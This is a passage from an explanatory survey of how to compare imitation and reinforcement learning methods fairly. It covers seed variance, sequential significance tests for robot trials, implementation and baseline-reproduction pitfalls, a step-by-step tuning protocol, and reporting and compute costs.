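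The third tool, a performance profile, plots the share of runs that score above each threshold τ:

profile(τ) = number of runs with a score above τ / total number of runs.

If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is better by any reasonable summary. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which scores matter most.

The profile is especially useful in imitation learning, where the interquartile mean can hide failures. Suppose a method scores 0.9 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the rest. The failures all fall in the discarded bottom quarter, so the interquartile mean is 0.9, although the ordinary mean is 0.72. In a five-task benchmark, a method could fail every run of one task without lowering its interquartile mean. The profile shows these failures because it drops to 0.8 just above τ = 0.

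### What the re-analysis found

Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games with limited training, then drew small samples from those runs to mimic the number of runs in a typical paper. The published median scores were often far too high or too low. Estimating the median with reasonable certainty took 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used three or five.

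The rule for reporting scores also changed a ranking. CURL had appeared to beat an older algorithm, DER, but CURL's paper had reported scores using a procedure that involved taking maximums. When the researchers evaluated DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's reported results. Their own runs strongly suggested that DER was the better algorithm.

On six simulated control tasks, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were said to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, many claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method in a random pair of runs on a random game, and one had a 40–50% chance. These results come from reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often claims in imitation learning are false, but many imitation learning papers use similar tasks and equally few seeds.

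Fixing the seeds doesn't solve the problem. A fixed set may happen to suit one algorithm. The researchers also found that repeating runs with the same seeds gave only weakly correlated scores, because some GPU operations are random.

### A precise score with the wrong settings

These tools don't account for how well the hyperparameters were tuned. Agarwal and colleagues mostly used the values from each algorithm's original paper, which was reasonable for checking published claims. But running a badly tuned baseline with 100 seeds gives a narrow interval around a misleading score. In Omi and colleagues' tests, tuning roughly doubled the average score.

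To include this third source of variation, researchers have to repeat the search as well as the training. They can draw several independent sets of configurations within the same tuning budget, choose a winner from each, retrain every winner with new seeds so that a lucky run in the search gives no advantage, and measure how much the final scores vary. Hussenot and colleagues did something close to this when they simulated practitioners by drawing many searches from one pool of trained agents. Reusing a pool takes far less compute than running new searches, but it doesn't test configurations outside the pool.

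### What a single seed can support

Most researchers can't run many seeds for every experiment, but they can limit their claims accordingly. *JEPA Policy* does this in a test of why its method works. The test stops the future-prediction loss from training the part of the network that also predicts the actions. With one seed, the average over eight tasks fell from 82.8% to 73.1%, close to the two-step policy's 73.8%. The paper concludes only that the average gain disappeared and that results on individual tasks became erratic, and it attaches "no significance statement to a single seed."

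This caution was justified because on one task, making coffee, the two-step policy scored 30% with this seed but 70% and 72.5% with the other two. That unlucky run accounts for 5 points of the full method's 9-point lead in the single-seed test.

Three seeds are also too few to show a significant difference by counting wins. If each win were a coin toss, all three tosses would agree in 2 of the 8 possible outcomes, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.25 even when the new method wins every time. It takes six seeds, all favouring the same method, to get below 0.05. The main comparison in *JEPA Policy* therefore uses the nine tasks as its data points rather than the seeds, which gives an average gain of 5.6 points with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.2. That interval measures consistency across tasks and still relies on three seeds for each.

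### How many trials a robot needs

For two policies with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% test is roughly

7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Halving the difference between two success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that telling 60% from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2026) reports that researchers usually run 20 to 30 on hardware. *JEPA Policy* unintentionally shows how uncertain such tests are. It tested the same checkpoint twice in the same scene and got 5 successes out of 10, then 9 out of 10.

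A standard significance test requires researchers to fix the number of trials in advance. If they add trials because the result was disappointing and test again, they get another chance of a false positive. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the overall false-positive rate to about 14%.

A sequential test allows researchers to check the results after every trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP for tasks scored only as success or failure. Before testing, researchers choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate. STEP spreads the risk of a false positive evenly over the planned trials and calculates which success counts justify stopping at each point. The table shows how many trials per policy it needed on real robots.

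| Comparison | Success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoint | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Carrot on a plate, two different models | 68% and 76% | no decision after 100 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | no decision after 100 |

The ranges come from different choices of the maximum number of trials. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the two carrot comparisons would need a maximum of about 500 trials per policy. Many of the gaps between algorithms in robot papers are about as small as the gaps in those comparisons, so 20 or 30 trials are too few to show which algorithm is better. STEP saves the most trials when the difference is large, and a small difference still takes many trials to detect.

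### Giving credit for partial success

Success rates discard information, since a robot that completes 90% of a task counts the same as one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore developed N-SCORE, a sequential test that accepts any progress score between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

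1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier trials. If the new policy isn't better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and keep the false-positive rate below 5%. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a clear success against a complete failure multiplies the evidence by 1.5, so eight such results in a row are enough.

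On five real-robot tasks with at most 50 trials per policy, STEP distinguished the policies on two tasks, after 15 and 23 trials. N-SCORE with progress scores distinguished them on four, after 12 to 36 trials. Neither method distinguished them on the fifth task.

But the two tests measure different things. A policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often, and its progress score depends on how the rubric weights each stage. Researchers who care about completed tasks should use progress scores only if they have good reason to think the two measures agree. They should also set the rubric before testing, as this study did.

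Comparing several policies requires more evidence than comparing two, because each comparison adds a chance of error. Six policies form 15 pairs, so splitting a 5% risk of error equally leaves 0.33% for each pair. AnyRank starts with a similar split but reassigns the risk from each decided pair to the undecided ones. It also uses the results so far to choose which policy to test next. Badithela and colleagues report that it needs up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous methods.

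### Blind trials and shared robots

All these calculations assume independent trials under the same conditions. If a researcher tests one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, changes in lighting or gripper wear can look like a difference between the policies. The person resetting the scene can also favour one policy without meaning to.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* deals with both problems by testing policies in bundles. In each bundle, every policy runs from the same starting arrangement, in random order, and the evaluator doesn't know which policy is running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) uses the same design to compare starting distributions for flow policies.

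Testing both policies from the same starting arrangements can also reduce the number of trials needed. If the policies tend to succeed and fail on the same arrangements, some of the random variation cancels when their success rates are compared. With a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes, the 16-point margin from 50 rollouts falls to 11, provided the analysis uses the paired results.

A small test can be inconclusive even when it is blind. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example report comparing two policies, with 20 blind trials each over ten starting arrangements. If both policies had a true success rate of 80%, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 25 percentage points. Repeating the same few arrangements also leaves other conditions untested. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 rollouts to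 estimate a single success rate to within 10 points, but notes that for claims about unseen objects, the number of objects matters most.

Shared test sites make it practical to run more trials. *AutoEval* (2025) offers public access to robot stations that test policies around the clock and reduces human supervision time by more than 99%. *RoboArena* (2025) spreads the work across institutions. Evaluators run pairs of policies double-blind on tasks and scenes they choose, and the project combines the results into a ranking. This covers far more situations than one laboratory could, but the variety adds noise. N-SCORE needed 1,419 trials in total to distinguish four policies in RoboArena's data, and an older sequential test couldn't distinguish two of them even with all 641 available trials of each.

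## Implementations, shared code and what a paper should report

Programs that implement the same algorithm can perform very differently, so a statistically sound difference between two programs may not reflect a difference between their algorithms. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, compared five popular implementations of PPO, the on-policy learner in some versions of GAIL. They gave all five the same hyperparameters and trained each on 56 Atari games, with five seeds per game. Three implementations (Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines) beat a professional human tester's score in half of their runs, while the other two (RLlib and Tianshou) did so in fewer than 15%.

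Tianshou's developers traced the library's poor results to a misleading example in its repository, so some of this gap came from instructions rather than from the algorithm's code. Other researchers could easily have ended up with the same weak baseline, because Hundal and colleagues had followed each library's examples closely, as many users would.

The three strong implementations did about equally well overall, but differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three games would differ significantly by chance, but four of the nine p-values were below 0.001. The researchers found that one cause was a default setting that let episodes run longer in Baselines than in the other two programs, which stopped at 108,000 frames. On Atlantis, Baselines scored about 2.1 million points, compared with 0.9 million for each of the others. Giving Baselines the same limit lowered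 its Atlantis score to 0.8 million and removed the significant differences in three games, leaving six.

Replacing the code also changed the results behind published advice on network size and reward scale. In 2017, Islam, Henderson and colleagues tested settings for DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 extends, on HalfCheetah. They found that hidden layers of 400 and 300 units worked better than two layers of 100. When Hundal and colleagues repeated the test with the DDPG code from Stable Baselines3, the two networks did about equally well. The recommended reward scale also lost its advantage, but a batch size of 128 was still best. The new test used five seeds per value on one robot, so chance might explain some of the change.

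Findings about settings therefore depend on the code, as findings about algorithms do. Orsini and colleagues measured all their effects in a single program, so a discriminator learning rate of 10⁻⁶ that works there is a good starting point for another program but needs checking.

### Baselines from another paper's table

Many papers save time by copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper. The gap between the new method's score and the baseline's then also reflects any differences in code, demonstrations and environments. For example, GAIL's return on HalfCheetah is 3,010 in one published benchmark and 11,239 in the five-demonstration results of Arulkumaran and Lillrank. A new method with a return of 5,000 would be well above the first figure but less than half the second. GAIL in the first benchmark imitated an expert with a return of only 3,465, so neither comparison would show which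 algorithm is better.

Rerunning the baseline is better, but the new code may contain a mistake. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, connected six published vision-language-action models to a shared testing program and compared the results with the published scores. They describe several settings that caused large drops:

| Mistake | Success with the right setting | Success with the mistake |
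|---|---|---|
| Wrong source for the robot's readings of its own position (X-VLA, LIBERO) | 97.8% | 42% |
| Different formula for converting rotations (OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO's long tasks) | 95% | 56% |
| Missing gripper position and orientation (GR00T, SimplerEnv) | 30–55% | 0% |

A program with one of these mistakes still runs and produces a score. Choi and colleagues found the mistakes by comparing intermediate values with those from the original code, step by step. Someone with no published score to check against might have reported 42% as X-VLA's true performance.

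After the corrections, all six models came within 2.1 points of their published scores on LIBERO. On SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, two of the three models tested were still 6 and 8 points short. Researchers should therefore reproduce a baseline's published score before using it in a new comparison, and report any remaining gap.

### What shared code and data can fix

A shared library makes it easier to keep everything except the algorithm the same. The *imitation* library (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) provides seven algorithms. Its GAIL and AIRL implementations share most of the training code and differ only in the discriminator, and users can change the base learner without rewriting either method.

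Automated tests cover 98% of the library's code, but passing them doesn't guarantee that an algorithm reproduces its published results. On Ant, the library's AIRL had a return of −110, compared with −356 for a random policy, 2,126 for GAIL and 2,408 for the expert. Its normalised score was 0.09, while GAIL's was 0.90. The original AIRL paper reported good results on Ant, but with a custom version of the robot. The library's low score could be due to the different environment, the settings or an undiscovered error. Beating only this AIRL on Ant would therefore be very weak evidence for a new method.

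Using public demonstrations also ensures that methods are copying the same behaviour. In nearly all the papers that Arulkumaran and Lillrank reviewed, researchers had trained their own experts, so the behaviour being copied differed between papers. Arulkumaran and Lillrank instead used D4RL, a public collection made for offline reinforcement learning, and ignored its recorded rewards. The robomimic release provides shared recordings for robot manipulation. But researchers using the same recordings can still choose different inputs, action formats and reporting rules. On the Tool Hang task with object poses as input, BC-RNN's success rate is 19.3% in the robomimic study and 31% in the comparison by Chi and colleagues.

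Environments also change over time. Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026), in *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, use version 4 of the simulated robots, while the D4RL and Minari collections use version 2. They chose the newer version because it makes results easier to reproduce and will be supported for longer. The choice is sensible, but scores from the two versions belong in separate tables unless someone has checked that they agree. If a paper gives only the name "Hopper", readers can't tell from it which version was used.

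Their data collection also includes the expert's network weights, so researchers can run the expert and the learners from the same starting states. They tested every method on 10,000 seeds, but these seeds set the starting states of evaluation episodes and are not separate training runs.

Even shared evaluation code can test two policies under different conditions. *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a bug report for LeRobot, an open-source robot learning library. On the LIBERO benchmark, the order of starting states depended on when the policy finished its episodes. Two policies could therefore face different starting states, which would undermine a paired comparison. The paper describes a program that checks for this by comparing evaluation logs.

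Physical robots are even harder to copy exactly. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark for real robots, tests ACT in an original setup and a rebuilt one. In unfamiliar scenes, ACT folded a towel in 9 of 15 trials in the original setup and in none of 15 in the rebuilt one. It put a bowl on a coaster once in the original setup and four times in the rebuilt one. A score from another laboratory's robot is therefore a poor baseline, even when both laboratories use the same design.

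### A protocol for a fair comparison

The steps below are in order because it is easy to adjust the early choices, even unintentionally, after seeing results.

1. State the question. Researchers may want to know which complete method works best, or whether one new idea helps when everything else stays the same. Without a stated question, they can mistake a gain from a larger network for evidence about a reward formula.
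2. Use the same base learner for every method, or justify using different ones. This prevents an imitation method from getting credit for a better reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. List every setting and its search range, for the baselines as well as the new method. The list should include input scaling, the discount factor and the treatment of episode ends. This exposes hidden differences and ranges that suit only one method.
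4. Fix the tuning budget and the selection signal. The budget covers the number of configurations, the seeds for each and the length of training. The signal may be the true return, task success or a proxy metric. Fixing both prevents researchers from searching until their preferred method wins.
5. Tune on some tasks and test on others. This prevents settings that happen to fit the benchmark from making a method look generally better. Where each task needs its own settings, researchers can at least keep some starting states for the final test.
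6. Train the chosen configurations again with new seeds. This removes the advantage of a lucky run in the search.
7. Publish all runs, including failed ones. Readers can then see how often a method fails and work out its expected best score for their own tuning budget.
8. Test each change separately. If a method adds a new reward, a larger critic and a different buffer, researchers should remove them one at a time. They should also retune any setting that depends on the removed part. Otherwise they may credit the wrong change, or make a part look essential only because the remaining settings no longer suit the method.

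Arulkumaran and Lillrank followed much of this protocol, with a common base learner, equal budgets and ten final seeds. But they tuned and tested on the same four robots, using the true return, so their scores don't show how well the settings would work on other robots. Scores can fall sharply on tasks not used for tuning. On the mazes of Gavenski and Rodrigues, one method fell from 21% on the validation set to 5% on the test set.

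### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the comparison and to judge whether it was fair.

| Item | Too vague | Specific enough |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | "Hopper" | Version, simulator, time limit and rule for ending episodes |
| Demonstrations | "10 expert demonstrations" | Dataset and version, who or what made them, steps kept, expert's return |
| Code | "We used PPO" | Library, version and every changed default |
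| Settings | Final values for the new method | Search ranges and final values for all methods |
| Tuning budget | "We tuned all methods" | Configurations, seeds and training steps for each method |
| Selection | "We report the best policy" | Metric, tasks and checkpoint rule |
| Final scores | "Averaged over 5 seeds" | Whether seeds are new, rollouts per seed, interval, all individual scores |
| Compute | "We used one GPU" | Total hours, including the search and failed runs |

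These details would fit in an appendix and a data file. The tuning budget and selection rule belong in the main text, since readers can't interpret a ranking without them.

### The cost, and cheaper designs

Arulkumaran and Lillrank compared six methods with three demonstration counts on four robots. They allowed 30 tuning trials for each method and demonstration count, and ran every trial on all four robots:

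search: 6 × 3 × 4 × 30 = 2,160 runs

final results: 6 × 3 × 4 × 10 seeds = 720 runs.

The total is 2,880 trained agents, three quarters of them for tuning. At 1 million steps each, they needed about 2.9 billion steps of practice. These figures leave out behavioural cloning, which needs no practice, and the agents trained while the researchers were developing their code.

Testing adds to the computation. With 30 evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps each after every 10,000 training steps, a run of 1 million training steps needs 3 million steps of testing. Testing ten times per run instead of 100 would cut this to 300,000 steps but give a less detailed learning curve.

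Most small groups don't have the compute for 2,880 runs, but they can often answer a narrower question. The table shows some alternatives, with runs counted at full length.

| Design | Search | Final | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 2,160 | 720 | 2,880 |
| 10 trials instead of 30 | 720 | 720 | 1,440 |
| Tune with one demonstration count only | 720 | 720 | 1,440 |
| Stop weak configurations early | 576 | 720 | 1,296 |
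| Two methods, one demonstration count | 240 | 80 | 320 |
| The same, tuned on two robots and tested on the other two | 120 | 40 | 160 |

Stopping early means training 30 configurations for a tenth of the usual time and only the best five to the end, which takes as much training as eight full runs. This favours methods that learn quickly, and Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that good settings for short training often didn't suit long training. Tuning with only one number of demonstrations would hurt AdRIL, whose most important setting changed with the amount of data. The last design is probably the best choice for a small group with one new idea. It uses about 6% of the original number of runs and still tests the settings on new tasks, although two test robots are too few for a general claim.

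Choi and colleagues cut the time for 2,000 test episodes from about 14 hours to 18 minutes by running 50 copies of the LIBERO simulator at once and grouping the model's predictions into batches. Faster testing makes larger tests practical for pretrained models, but it doesn't reduce the number of agents researchers need to train in a search.

Critics can also object that standard settings favour older methods, because researchers have spent years finding good values for them. A new method may need a different network or learning rate. Researchers can check this without a hyperparameter search by running both methods with the baseline's published settings and again with the new method's. With ten seeds on four robots, this takes 160 runs. If the new method wins under both sets of settings, its lead doesn't depend on which of the two is used. If each method wins with its own settings, both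 need tuning before anyone can rank them.

A common base learner can also stop a method from working, as probably happened to GMMIL, RED and DRIL. Each of the three could also be tested with its original learner, on one robot with one demonstration count. With 30 trials and ten final seeds per method, this would add 120 runs, or about 4% of the original study. If a method works with its original learner but fails with the common one, the paper can report that the combination failed rather than that the method is weak.

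### Conference checklists

The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers that don't include its checklist, which covers how authors chose their hyperparameters, what their error bars measure and how much compute they used. Authors should also disclose whether the project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs. But the checklist has no question about how many configurations they tried for each method, so authors can complete it honestly after tuning only their own. They can also answer "no" to a question if they give a good reason, and they don't have to release code unless it is central to the paper.

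The checklist dates from 2021 and draws on an earlier list for reproducible machine learning (NeurIPS, 2021). ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, largely based its own checklist on the NeurIPS one. Researchers now have more reason to repeat other people's work, because the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, is an official conference track for the first time (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026). NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) describes the track as an experiment. NeurIPS also lets authors submit a paper whose main contribution is understanding a negative result.

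Little evidence shows that these rules have changed how researchers compare methods, and no study appears to have measured whether imitation learning researchers now tune their baselines more fairly. Hundal and colleagues identified 23 papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable, and ten of them appeared at NeurIPS 2023, two years after the checklist began. Choi and colleagues collected published results for more than 509 robot models and found that 81% had scores on only one benchmark. Neither count compares papers from before and after the checklist, so neither shows whether practice has improved. Researchers could find out by sampling imitation learning papers from each year since 2018 and counting how many state the tuning budget for every method.
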